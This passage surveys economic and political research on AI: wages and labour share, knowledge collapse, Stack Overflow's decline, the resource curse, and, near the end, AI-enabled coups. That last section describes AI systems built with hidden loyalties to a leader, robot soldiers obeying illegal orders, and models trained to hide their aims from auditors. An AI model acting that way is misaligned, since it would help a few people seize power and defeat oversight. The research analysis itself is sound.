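Workers in this example can live on their wages, but they receive none of the other 95% of income unless they own some of the compute or the government redistributes that income. History is a better guide than the model to how this might change politics.

### What happens if land is scarce

*Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2017) studies machines that substitute perfectly for workers but still need other things, such as buildings or land. In the short run, adding a small amount of machine labour lowers wages, and existing workers lose exactly what the owners of capital gain.

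For example, suppose output is the square root of the product of capital and labour, and capital and labour each receive half of it. With 100 units of capital and 100 human workers, output is 100 and the workers earn 50. Now add 300 robots that do the same work as people. Output rises to 200, but the wage per worker halves, so the human workers earn 25. If investors then expand capital to 400 units, output reaches 400 and the human workers earn 50 again, but their share of output has fallen from 50% to 12.5%.

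Wages cannot recover in this way if the scarce input is land, because nobody can make four times as much of it. Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that real wages would then fall and landowners would collect the gains. Even if wages held steady, workers might have to move further from city centres as richer people bid up housing prices. At worst, an unskilled worker's wage could fall below the cost of staying alive.

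Restrepo accepts that the no-AGI zone fails as a proof if the zone has to compete with machines for land or energy. He replies that AI could increase the supply of these resources, and that wages and land rents combined would still rise. But a worker who rents her home could still be worse off, because she pays land rent rather than receiving it.

### What the model can and cannot establish

Restrepo shows that, under certain assumptions, AI could do every job without pushing wages to zero, and workers could earn good wages even if the economy no longer needed them. The model can't be used to establish whether those assumptions are true, or to predict when the changes would come, who would own the compute or how governments would respond.

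Thompson and colleagues question several of the assumptions. Assuming constant returns in labour and compute alone leaves out materials such as rare earths. Restrepo's function F also turns work directly into people's welfare, which hides changes in what they want. As people grow richer, they spend more of their income on healthcare, education and entertainment, and some may value creative work for its own sake. Wages might also not match what workers add to output, for instance if a few companies became powerful enough to set them.

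Restrepo assumes that compute will keep growing. Thompson and colleagues point out that annual improvement in microprocessor performance fell from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–2018. Better algorithms can compensate for slower chips, but if costs stopped falling, investors might have no reason to keep building data centres. Compute would then level off, and so would the decline in the labour share. Doubling compute might also fail to double useful output if unchecked AI work damages the economy's capital, as *Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues.

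### Models in which people keep a large share

If machines can never do some essential work, the labour share of income can stay above zero. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* divides work into cognitive and physical tasks and assumes that buyers spend a fixed fraction of income on each. If half of spending goes to physical work and only people can do it, the labour share settles at 50%, however much compute there is. In the paper's numerical example, machines take over cognitive work after about 11 years and physical work after about 92, when the labour share falls to zero. Those dates mean little because the example has a workforce of only about 500,000 people.

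In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) treat tasks as "weak links", meaning that a shortage of one limits output even if the others are unlimited. On their preferred assumptions, infinite productivity in everything that software now does would raise American output by only about 2% or less. When machines do some tasks almost for free, spending shifts to the tasks that are still scarce. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* similarly notes that computers do an enormous amount of work but take up a tiny part of household budgets.

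Jones and Tonetti simulate three futures. If machines eventually do every task, labour's share of income falls to zero, as in Restrepo's model. If people always do the last 3% of tasks, labour's share rises towards 100%. If the fraction of tasks people do keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, labour keeps a little over 60%. The outcome therefore depends on what happens to the last few tasks, and Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that they can't tell from past automation which path the economy is on. Their measure of past automation is also shaky, because they got it by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over.

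People might also keep a large share of income because customers want a human to do some kinds of work. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas predicts growth in a "relational sector" of teachers, nurses, performers and others whose presence is part of what customers buy. In an experiment with art prints, being the only copy raised bids by 44% for a human-made print, but by only 21% if AI had been involved. Rich households also spend disproportionately on restaurants, entertainment and education. Imas accepts that the labour share may fall, but expects it to remain substantial.

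The economist Philip Trammell gives a simple version of this argument in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). Suppose people's satisfaction is

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L is the quantity of things that only people can provide, such as concerts by human musicians. Machine-made goods can give ten times as much satisfaction in total, but each extra one soon adds very little. If L stays at 1, the labour share is about 9% when K is 1, 52% when K is 5 and 99% when K is 10. People end up with so many machine-made goods that they spend nearly all their money on concerts.

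Trammell nevertheless expects the labour share to approach zero, mainly because inventors keep creating new things to buy. The original Coca-Cola had more than half of American soda sales in 1940 and has less than a fifth today, although the drink is the same. AI could invent new goods much faster. Human services also take up time, and a person with astonishing machine-made entertainment might not attend a concert even if it were free.

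Trammell's argument is stronger for the long run. Imas's spending data compare rich and poor households choosing from the same goods, so they can't show what people would buy after decades of new inventions. The analogy with soda is also loose, since people may care about human company in a way they don't care about a brand. But a high labour share wouldn't necessarily restore workers' bargaining power. If everyone worked as a musician or a guide, a general strike would be miserable, but food and electricity would keep coming. By contrast, the workers who did Jones and Tonetti's last 3% of tasks could bring the economy to a halt.

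### Redistribution and ownership of compute

If the economy grows enough, a small tax could replace a lot of lost income. In the example with 60 units of labour income, a tax on compute income could not double workers' incomes at the start, because compute earns only 40 units. By year 15, a tax of less than 5% would be enough. Marginal Revolution's *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026) reports a similar result for a scenario in which labour's share falls to 22.9% and the economy grows by 10% a year. Transfers of 5.3% of national income would keep labour as a whole as well off as it would have been without AI.

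Korinek and Stiglitz defend such transfers as a substitute for insurance. If people could have insured themselves before knowing whether they would be inventors or displaced workers, the winners would now be compensating the losers. They favour taxes on land and other things in fixed supply, because these taxes do not reduce the supply. They also suggest taxing windfall profits on existing capital, though tax officials would have trouble separating existing capital from new investment. Other options include shortening patents, so that inventions become cheap sooner, and giving workers shares in companies.

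Governments could also encourage inventors to build technology that raises demand for workers. Korinek and Stiglitz (2026), in *Steering Technological Progress*, find that this becomes more valuable as technology begins to devalue labour, but only until labour has lost so much of its value that redistribution does more good.

Restrepo mentions that the income from compute could be shared by paying everyone a universal income, or by treating compute as a public resource, like land, and distributing what it earns. In the invented example, a public fund that owned 5% of the compute would receive 2 units in the first year and 64 in year 15, more than all wages combined. The fund would grow with the economy without anyone having to vote for a higher payment. It would be cheap to set up only if it bought its stake before investors expected such growth, and a later government could still sell the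 stake.

Private ownership is very uneven. Larry Fink, the head of the investment company BlackRock, says 40% of Americans have no meaningful exposure to capital markets (Lichtenberg, 2026, *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*). If compute earned most of the income, these Americans would depend almost entirely on transfers for any share of its growth.

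## Economic models of lost skill and shared knowledge

Restrepo's result about wages takes people's skills as given, while *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models how AI changes what people know. In the model, AI advice helps everyone who uses it, but people with good advice put less effort into learning, so the whole community ends up knowing less. If the advice is accurate enough, shared knowledge can disappear.

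### Why good advice can reduce what everyone knows

A doctor needs two kinds of knowledge to treat a patient. General knowledge, such as how a disease works, is useful to every doctor. Context-specific knowledge is about the particular patient, such as her symptoms and the other medicines she takes. The two are complements, so more of one makes the other more valuable. A doctor who has noted every symptom but doesn't understand the disease can't choose a treatment.

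Working through a hard case teaches the doctor about both her patient and the disease. She does it mainly for her patient. What she learns about the disease also reaches other doctors, but she gains almost nothing from that, so it doesn't affect how hard she works. In the model, AI advice covers only the individual case. It therefore replaces the learning that motivated her, and as a side effect, other doctors lose what she would have learned about the disease.

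Acemoglu and colleagues measure knowledge by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of an estimate. X is the precision of the community's general knowledge, and Y is the precision of one person's knowledge of her own case. A judgement is correct if it falls within one unit of the truth. At precision z, the chance of this is

G(z) = 2Φ(√z) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the simplest version, a person succeeds only if both judgements are correct, so her expected payoff is

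G(X) × G(Y) − e^c / c

Here e is her effort, and c, which is greater than 1, determines how quickly the cost of effort rises. Her knowledge of the case combines what she knew already, what her effort adds, and the precision of the AI's advice, τ:

Y = Y₀ + k·e + τ

She works until a little more effort would cost as much as it gained her:

e^(c−1) = k × G(X) × g(Y)

The function g is the slope of G, and it falls as Y rises, so better advice reduces effort. Less general knowledge reduces it too, because G(X) is smaller. The next cohort of people then inherits general knowledge of

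X′ = 1 / (D + 1 / (X + M·e))

M is larger when more people share what they learn. D reflects how fast the world changes and makes old knowledge out of date, for instance when new diseases appear.

### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers: Y₀ = 1, k = 1, c = 1.2, M = 100,000 and D = 0.25. Without AI, general knowledge settles at X = 3.78. People then get the general judgement right 95% of the time and their own case right 68% of the time, so they succeed 65% of the time. The burden of effort is too small to matter here.

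Weak AI (τ = 0.25) raises the chance of judging one's own case correctly to 74%, and accurate AI (τ = 1) raises it to 84%. Each cohort's effort added about 63 units to shared knowledge before AI, but the first cohort with accurate AI adds only 0.92. The second cohort therefore inherits 1 / (0.25 + 1/4.70) = 2.16 and gets the general judgement right 86% of the time.

| Cohort | General judgement correct, weak AI | Success, weak AI | General judgement correct, accurate AI | Success, accurate AI |
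|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 70% | 95% | 80% |
| 2 | 94% | 69% | 86% | 72% |
| 3 | 93% | 69% | 80% | 67% |
| 4 | 93% | 69% | 75% | 63% |
| 6 | 93% | 69% | 69% | 58% |
| 11 | 93% | 69% | 60% | 50% |

The first cohort does much better with accurate AI than with weak AI or none. By the third, people would have been better off with weak AI, and by the fourth, with none. In every cohort, using the AI is the best choice given the knowledge people have inherited.

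### When the high-knowledge state disappears

A steady state is a level of knowledge that stays the same from one cohort to the next. Zero general knowledge is always a steady state, because people with no general knowledge have no reason to study their own case. Whether a community can slide towards zero depends on how strongly effort responds to its reward. The elasticity of effort, 1/(c − 1), is the percentage by which effort falls when the reward falls by 1%.

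If the elasticity is below 4, any community that starts with some knowledge ends up at the same high level, although better AI lowers that level. If it is above 4, as in the example, where it is 5, zero knowledge is a stable steady state. There can also be a high stable steady state, with a tipping point between the two. A community that falls below the tipping point loses the rest of its knowledge.

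| AI precision τ | Own case correct | General judgement correct, high state | Long-run success, high state | Tipping point for general judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% | 95% | 65% | Under 1% |
| 0.25 | 74% | 93% | 69% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 78% | 89% | 70% | 7% |
| 0.8 | 82% | 73% | 60% | 27% |
| 1 | 84% | No high state | 0% | Every community collapses |

As the AI improves, the high state falls and the tipping point rises, until they meet at a precision of about 0.88. Just below that precision, people still get the general judgement right about half the time. With slightly better AI, the high state no longer exists and knowledge is eventually lost.

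Welfare rises at first because advice is most valuable when people know little about their own case. Each further improvement helps less, while each loss of general knowledge hurts more as that knowledge becomes scarce. In the example, welfare peaks at a precision a little over 0.4. Acemoglu and colleagues find a similar peak even when the elasticity is below 4, though welfare then declines smoothly instead of dropping suddenly.

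### Less precise advice and better pooling

One remedy is to deliberately make AI advice less precise by adding random noise. If a community has already fallen below its tipping point, a regulator would first withhold all AI advice until people had rebuilt their knowledge, then allow it up to the best precision.

This would be hard to defend to the people living through it. In the example, the first cohort would have to accept a success rate of about 70% when 80% was available, to benefit people who came later. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, add that no company wants to degrade its own product and that a country leading in AI has little reason to agree to a limit. They think rules for single professions, or warnings like those on medicines, are more realistic.

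The other remedy is to share human knowledge more widely, which raises M and never reduces welfare in the model. If M were ten times larger in the example, the collapse point would rise from 0.88 to about 1.5. With accurate AI, people would then succeed 77% of the time in the long run. But the returns diminish because the precision a community can tolerate grows only with the logarithm of M.

*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies AI aggregators, which learn from people's beliefs and feed a summary back to them. Several aggregators, each trained on local or specialised data, improve learning in every environment the paper considers. Replacing them with one global aggregator makes learning worse on at least one question. A single chatbot that everyone consults may therefore be a poor substitute for many separate professional communities.

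### What if AI adds to knowledge itself?

The basic model assumes that AI contributes no general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues relax this in an extension, where AI adds s units in each period:

X′ = 1 / (D + 1 / (X + M·e + s))

Knowledge can then no longer fall to zero, although more accurate advice still reduces it. In the example with accurate AI, setting s = 1 is enough to keep the general judgement correct 82% of the time and success at 69%, even though one unit is less than 2% of what human effort used to contribute. In this case, people know less than they did before AI, but they make better decisions.

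Kallel and El Louadi consider the model's most vulnerable assumption to be that AI adds nothing to shared knowledge. Their example of AlphaFold, an AI system whose predictions of protein structures any biologist can use, supports this view. AI might also help people share more, for instance by turning a programmer's quick fix into proper documentation. Acemoglu and colleagues themselves note that AI creates real knowledge most easily where a computer can check the result, as in games or formal proofs. The assumption is therefore weakest in mathematics and programming, and more reasonable in fields where checking an answer takes years.

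AI-written text could also do harm if developers train new models on it. In *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, Baumann and colleagues (2026) study how this makes the new models less accurate and less varied. The harm in a field depends on how much AI-written material ends up in the training data.

Whether the trap exists depends on the elasticity of effort, which nobody has measured. Kallel and El Louadi expect it to differ between occupations. Licensing, liability and professional pride keep doctors and engineers learning even when a machine can provide the answer, but people who study only to get a task done may stop quickly. Kallel and El Louadi suggest comparing teams that receive AI tools at different times, but warn that this would measure public contributions more easily than effort.

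They also propose testing the theory by checking whether AI advice eventually gets worse in fields where shared knowledge has declined. This would test their own simplified version better than the original. In the equations of Acemoglu and colleagues, τ is fixed, so the advice stays accurate while people lose the ability to use it.

In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that every person in the model lives for one period and has the same motives. Real communities include older experts who teach and correct others for reasons other than getting help with their own cases. Their contribution would work like s, so zero would no longer be a steady state. This is a good reason to doubt complete collapse. But those experts were once novices who had to solve problems themselves, so their contribution may not last if novices stop doing that.

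The model also assumes that people still make the decisions. If an AI did the whole job, it would supply its own general knowledge, and human ignorance would matter mainly when someone had to check the work or take over.

### The decline of Stack Overflow

The closest thing to a real-world test is Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. A programmer who explains a fix there gains little, but thousands of others may read the explanation. According to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026), the site received 207,204 new questions in March 2014 and 1,442 in July 2026. The yearly total fell from 1.34 million in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, to about 109,000 in 2025.

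Activity on Stack Overflow was declining long before ChatGPT. Weekly posts, counting both questions and answers, fell from about 110,000 in 2016 to 60,000 in 2022. To separate the effect of AI from this trend, *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared Stack Overflow with four similar sites. Two served programmers in Russia and China, where ChatGPT was officially unavailable, and two covered mathematics, which ChatGPT was then bad at. Six months after ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by 25% relative to the other sites. New and expert users cut back by similar amounts, and the votes that posts received hardly changed, so the loss was not limited to the worst questions.

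This comparison cannot rule out causes specific to Stack Overflow. The site had a reputation for hostile moderation, and Poleg notes in *Questions Humans Still Ask* that a 2023 moderators' strike and new rules on AI content may have affected later figures.

There is also evidence against a general decline in asking people for help. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compared 26 advice communities on Reddit with 90 hobby communities. Ibrahim and Zaki ruled out a fall in posts of more than 3.4% in the six months after ChatGPT's release. They also repeated the analysis for 66 earlier dates and found apparent effects as large as the published ones, because posting trends in different kinds of community were already diverging.

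Their result casts doubt on the exact figure of 25%, but drift is a poor explanation for a 92% fall in the number of questions asked each year between 2022 and 2025. AI may have become useful to programmers sooner than to people with legal or medical problems.

The kinds of questions that disappeared also fit the idea that AI replaced them. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, classified questions about the programming language Python. Within three years of ChatGPT's release, basic questions fell from 33% of the total to 7%, while advanced questions rose from 15% to 54%. The loss of basic questions was concentrated in topics where AI had plenty of material to learn from. But the total number of questions shrank so much that the number of advanced questions also fell by roughly 70% between 2022 and 2025, assuming the whole site had the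 same mix.

Programmers kept raising new problems, at least in the early period. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* reports that questions combining topics in new ways rose by 3.9% around ChatGPT's release. But the answers may have become less useful. Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026) found in *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* that habitual answerers wrote fewer answers in the first year. Habitual askers wrote more answers, but their answers increasingly resembled ChatGPT's, and the people who asked the questions accepted a smaller share of them.

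This evidence supports one step of the model, that people share less in public when AI can help them privately, but it does not show that they learn less. Kallel and El Louadi point out that the same reasoning may now take place in private chats and company wikis. In that case the knowledge still exists, but other programmers can't read it, and as del Rio-Chanona and colleagues note, AI companies own the data from conversations with their models. That would be closer to concentration of control than to knowledge collapse.

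### Which workers a firm keeps in practice

A firm that hands a job to AI may still want people who can take over when the AI fails. In *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026), Singh, Ghosh and Dai ask when such a firm would pay to keep its workers in practice. It could require them to handle a minimum number of cases without AI, or to commit to a judgement before they see the AI's. Shell, for example, requires early-career employees to frame a problem before they use AI.

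In the model, the AI has capability a and fails with probability p. A worker has skill s, which is lower than a. The firm chooses h, the share of the work that passes through the worker, between 0 and 1. When the AI works, output is

a + δ·h·(s − a)

where δ is how much the worker's involvement affects the result. Since s is below a, practice lowers output today. When the AI fails, output is just s. The worker's skill in the next period is

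s′ = s + (1 − p) × [h(φp + γ) − γ] × (a − s)

Here γ is the rate at which workers lose skill when the AI does everything, and φ is the rate at which they learn when they are involved. Skill stays constant if h = γ / (φp + γ). With φ = 0.5 and γ = 0.3, values that Singh and colleagues use in their examples, h must be 57% if the AI fails 45% of the time and 92% if it fails 5% of the time. A more reliable AI gives workers fewer chances to practise during failures, so the firm has to deliberately create more opportunities for practice.

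A firm whose workers cannot leave aims for skills just good enough for emergencies. It gives the least skilled workers the most practice, because they improve fastest and the firm can bring them up to that level without paying high wages. In one of the paper's examples, with a = 0.5, the firm keeps workers with skill below about 0.22 fully involved, involves those between 0.22 and 0.29 some of the time, and lets the skills of workers above 0.29 decline.

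That firm expects its AI to fail 35% of the time in the next period. If it expected 30% instead, it would stop paying for practice in the same model. Making the AI more capable would not have this effect, because the worker's skill matters to the firm only when the AI isn't working.

Firms now rely on systems that fail far less often than this, so the model suggests that many would let their workers' skills lapse. But the model includes only the output lost during a failure. A hospital, or the accountancy firm that missed its filing deadline, could lose much more than a day's output and would have reason to pay for more practice.

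### When workers can change jobs

Singh and colleagues then add a second, identical firm that pays the same wages. Workers prefer the firm that will teach them more, so practice now helps a firm attract staff as well as prepare for failures.

This can reverse which workers the firm chooses to give practice. Offering practice is most useful for attracting people whose skill is already close to the AI's, because extra skill raises their future wages the most and the firm loses little output by involving them. The least skilled workers, who would have received the most practice from a single firm, may receive none. If these are mainly newcomers, they lose their chance to become competent.

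AI progress also has different effects when workers can move. A more capable AI leads firms to offer more practice, because workers have more to learn from it. Greater reliability can increase or decrease practice, and in one example practice peaks when the AI fails about half the time. That peak depends on the assumption that people learn best from a system that sometimes works and sometimes fails.

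Mobility can also reduce training overall. If workers care little about what a job will teach them, offering practice attracts few of them, and a firm may lose the workers it trains to its rival. Each firm then provides no more practice than it would if it were the only firm, and usually less. In another example, one firm trains its workers fully and the other doesn't train at all. The firm that doesn't train earns more per worker (7.73 against 7.47) because it can hire workers the other has trained. Requiring every firm to keep its staff in practice would remove that advantage.

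## Historical comparisons and scenarios of concentrated power

A firm in Singh and colleagues' model maintains its workers' skills only if it expects to need them. Several writers share Kulveit and colleagues' premise that something similar is true of countries, where rulers and owners bargain with ordinary people because they need their work, taxes and military service. Their evidence comes partly from history, especially of oil states, and partly from scenarios in which a small group uses AI to seize power.

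### Why the powerful have needed people

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) gives two reasons why governments and companies look after people. People bring in money through taxes or profits, and they can threaten whoever is in charge by voting or rebelling. For example, a software company that is short of programmers offers them free meals and does their laundry.

Weapons technology has changed how many people rulers need. Drago and Laine cite research on the ancient world, where bronze was so scarce that it could equip only a small elite of chariot warriors. Ironworking later made it possible to arm much of the population. Armies came to rely on massed infantry, power spread more widely, and economic inequality fell.

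*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes a later bargain of this kind. The industrial revolution destroyed traditional ways of life and raised the threat of socialist revolution, so governments built welfare states to head it off.

Drago and Laine attribute states' better treatment of their citizens partly to the fact that states needed human labour, but also to Enlightenment ideas and growing wealth. The last two causes could outlast that need, though nobody knows for how long.

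### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine think AI that replaces labour would be more like oil than the steam engine. Such AI takes enormous capital to develop, and the few organisations likely to control it could earn money from it without relying on the population. Many countries with plentiful oil or minerals have poor citizens and unaccountable governments, a pattern known as the resource curse. Drago and Laine call the AI version the intelligence curse.

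Suppose a government spends $10 billion on schools, and the pupils earn an extra $40 billion over their working lives. With a 30% tax on wages, the government gets back $12 billion. If AI does most of the work and schooling adds only $5 billion to wages, the government gets back $1.5 billion, and would close the schools if it cared only about revenue.

One objection is that people will always want humans to do some jobs, such as teaching. Drago and Laine reply that parents may want human teachers, but nobody with money will have a reason to pay for them. Their reply is convincing only if parents have little money. In Restrepo's model, total wages hold up even as the labour share falls towards zero, so parents could still hire teachers.

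Oil states have turned out very differently from one another. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Each country earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and each kept the same autocrat from then on. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained in abject poverty.

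Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers spend on welfare when they fear being overthrown. Drago and Laine doubt that this would protect people from a government with advanced AI, which could detect most plots early and put down an uprising with drones. But the comparison shows that two governments with similar income and little need for their citizens' taxes can behave very differently.

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. If AI companies came to supply a share closer to what oil supplies in Norway (about 30%) or Saudi Arabia (75%), that would be a sign of the intelligence curse, though an ambiguous one. The Democratic Republic of the Congo gets about a third of its revenue from mining, roughly Norway's share from oil, yet almost three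 quarters of its people live on less than $2.15 a day.

### Does oil make countries less democratic?

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) tested the political side of the resource curse with data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He compared each country's reliance on oil exports with its democracy score five years later, on a scale from 0 to 10. He controlled for the country's earlier score, income, Muslim share of the population, and OECD membership, as well as the year.

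Each extra percentage point of national income from oil exports was associated with a score about 0.035 lower. In Angola, Nigeria and Kuwait, where oil exports were worth about 45% of national income, the difference was roughly 1.5 points. Other minerals had a similar effect, but food and other farm exports did not. That fits the theory, because farming employs many people and brings the state less money.

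The effect was much smaller in rich countries. Ross calculated what would happen if a country of 20 million people started to export $10 billion of oil a year. Its score would fall by 0.93 points within five years if its initial income were $800 per person, but by only 0.16 if it were $8,000. This weakens the comparison with AI, because countries that earn a lot from AI may well be rich already.

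Ross's result also relied on differences between countries, which could have causes other than oil. Saudi Arabia and Denmark, for example, differ in many ways besides their oil exports. When he compared each country only with itself over time, oil no longer had a statistically significant effect.

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, took this objection much further. They followed 53 countries that relied on natural resources, using data going back to 1800. As resource income rose, democracy declined in 8 of them, increased in 19, and showed no clear pattern in the other 26. They concluded that there was no resource curse.

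Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found two problems, one of which was the lack of a control group. If patients who take a new drug recover more slowly than untreated patients, the drug may be doing harm. Oil states became somewhat more democratic after the mid-1970s, but other countries improved much more.

Oil made little money for most governments before the 1970s. As late as 1949, only four countries produced more than $100 of oil per person a year, in 2007 prices. In poorer countries, foreign companies kept most of the profits until governments took over their oil industries. By one estimate, governments' share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

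Andersen and Ross tested whether the effect of oil changed around 1980. They found little sign that oil hindered democracy before then and strong signs that it did afterwards, even when they compared each country with itself over time. After 1980, countries that produced little or no oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of oil producers.

The size of oil's effect on democracy is less certain. In one version of the model, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowered a country's democracy score by 1 point out of 100 over five years. When the turning point was moved from 1980 to 1984, the drop was 4.7 points. Oil explains only an estimated 4.5% or so of the variation in scores within authoritarian oil producers. The study also cannot prove that the government takeovers caused the effect.

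Ross (2013) reviewed later research in *The Politics of the Resource Curse* and described the evidence that oil helps authoritarian governments survive as robust. There are regional exceptions. According to *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, the political scientist Thad Dunning found that Latin American countries with oil were more democratic on average than those without it, and that dictatorships there were more likely to become democratic if they had oil.

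Oil seems to help dictators stay in power more than it turns democracies into dictatorships. Andersen and Ross cite studies in which oil had no average effect on countries that were already democratic. By analogy, AI revenue might help an existing dictatorship survive, but oil is much weaker evidence that AI revenue would destroy an established democracy.

The political effect of oil wealth also depended on who received it. When foreign companies kept the profits, oil did little to protect rulers from demands for democracy. If AI companies kept most of their profits and paid little tax, governments would not gain the wealth that made oil states independent of their citizens. They might instead depend on the companies, which would be a different kind of concentrated power.

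### Norway, and the limits of the comparison

Norway is the best-known example of a country that avoided the resource curse. It put its oil money into a public fund now worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. By the time it found oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905 and had a capable civil service, working courts and a critical press. Drago and Laine conclude that good institutions can protect people but are rare and take a long time to build.

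Norway's experience is encouraging for countries with strong institutions, but the Norwegian government still needs its citizens to pay most of its taxes, staff its ministries and serve in its army. Norway therefore can't show whether democracy would survive if AI filled those roles too.

All the evidence from oil has the same gap, since every oil state still employs human officials and soldiers. Oil states also have a long-term reason to develop other industries, because oil runs out or loses its value. Saudi Arabia has changed some of its treatment of women while trying to attract new businesses. AI, by contrast, would not run out and might keep improving.

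Drago and Laine conclude that the intelligence curse would be stronger than the resource curse. Their conclusion would follow if AI replaced almost everyone, including soldiers and officials. If it replaced only part of the workforce, the countries that develop AI could still have more varied economies and more tax revenue from wages than most oil states.

Drago and Laine think the outcome is avoidable. They propose building AI that makes people more productive, spreading control of it widely, and strengthening democratic institutions. They also want better defences against AI catastrophes, partly because fear of such catastrophes could persuade governments to centralise control of AI.

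### Carvalho's worst case

Carvalho, an Oxford economist, describes an unlikely but catastrophic scenario, which he calls a tail risk. In it, governments desperate for economic growth and afraid of foreign rivals exempt AI companies from ordinary rules. The companies absorb much of the energy and transport industries and become partners of the security services. They could then punish a country by cutting off its access to AI, which Carvalho compares to a national strike.

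If AI could do most human work, elites would no longer depend on workers, so they would have reason to undo reforms such as public education and no self-interested reason to support a universal basic income. Competition from AI might discourage people from learning, and young people would have fewer skilled adults to learn from. AI could then overtake people partly because people had become less capable.

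The first step depends on whether the leading AI companies can keep rivals from catching up cheaply, but Carvalho says the other two steps don't. Even if many suppliers offered cheap AI, elites might no longer need workers, though other people could at least use AI too. He still considers competition policy a critical tool.

Carvalho sees colonialism's devastation of Indigenous societies as the closest precedent. This comparison may help explain how people lose their skills and sense of purpose when their way of life collapses. It is less useful for predicting how elites would behave, because colonised people had no vote in the colonising country, whereas the owners of AI companies would start out subject to the same courts and elections as the people they displaced.

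### Office jobs and the spread of democracy

Myerson (2026), in *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, makes a narrower argument that does not require AI to do all work. He starts with a division between workers that became obvious during the covid-19 pandemic. "Networkers" could work from home because their jobs involved receiving information, applying what they knew and sending out new information. "Caretakers" had to go out because they looked after things in a particular place.

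Nineteenth-century inventions mostly helped networkers. Motors replaced muscle power, while electric communication carried information over long distances and increased the value of people who could interpret it. Office work then expanded enormously in the twentieth century. Myerson suggests that this growth created a large, educated middle class, which may have helped democracy spread.

AI could reverse this, because a system with enough examples of expert work could in principle learn any job people do through a computer. Myerson expects larger organisations with fewer people directing them.

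For example, a company with 10,000 workers where each manager supervises ten people needs 1,111 managers: 1,000 for the workers, 100 for those managers, 10 for those 100, and one chief executive. If AI lets each manager supervise 100 people, the company needs only 100 managers and a chief executive, and more than 1,000 people no longer have any part in running it.

Myerson presents this as informed speculation, and the historical link is uncertain. Office work and democracy grew over roughly the same period, but democratic governments paid for a lot of schooling, so democracy may have helped create the educated middle class. If AI took over only office work, electricians, nurses and lorry drivers would keep their bargaining power, and they could still shut down a city by striking.

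But office workers also have power because they see what their organisations are doing and can object, delay or tell a journalist. If AI replaced them, a leader who wanted to break the law would need to persuade far fewer people.

### Why coups have needed many people

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research group Forethought, examines how someone might use AI to seize power. Even dictators rely on people who can refuse to cooperate. In 1973, President Nixon's attorney general and his deputy both resigned rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating the president. A third official dismissed the prosecutor, but the resignations had already turned the order into a national scandal.

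Plotters overthrew governments more than 200 times between 1950 and 2010, though rarely in mature democracies. A few battalions could be enough if the rest of the army didn't intervene, so plotters often tried to convince everyone that they had already won.

Davidson and colleagues consider what would happen if AI surpassed the best human experts in strategy, persuasion, weapons design and hacking, and robots could replace soldiers. They identify three conditions that would make a coup more likely.

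**An AI workforce loyal to one leader.** Suppose a country facing war buys robot soldiers in a hurry. The developers train them to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which comes first. The robots may then follow an illegal order that human soldiers would have refused. A president could also replace civil servants with AI systems that put presidential instructions first.

Senior people at an AI company are the most likely to build hidden loyalties into a system, although officials or foreign governments might also try. Researchers have already trained simple systems to hide their aims. Davidson and colleagues say this deception was basic and easy to discover in 2025, but they worry that future systems would hide their loyalties too well for outside auditors to detect.

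If only a few executives or officials had access to the strongest AI, they might get far better advice on strategy, law and propaganda than anyone who opposed them. Rising costs could reduce the number of leading developers, or a government could merge their work into one project. Inside a company, AI could replace most of the researchers who now use the strongest models, leaving only the company's leaders with access.

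The last condition is especially uncertain. Davidson and colleagues report that the cost of developing a leading model was rising about 2.5-fold a year, while the computing power needed for a given level of performance was falling threefold a year. More than twenty groups had trained models near the frontier since 2020, compared with four in the two decades before. Davidson and colleagues still think concentration is more likely, partly because AI that speeds up AI research could turn a lead of a few months into an enormous one.

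Many governments have legal powers that they rarely use because they don't have enough staff. A leader might use AI to exercise these powers against opponents, without needing robot soldiers. For example, a tax office that can investigate only a few hundred people a year might become able to investigate every donor to the opposition. A series of such steps could weaken a democracy until the leader no longer had to worry about losing an election.

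### Safeguards, and how they relate to security

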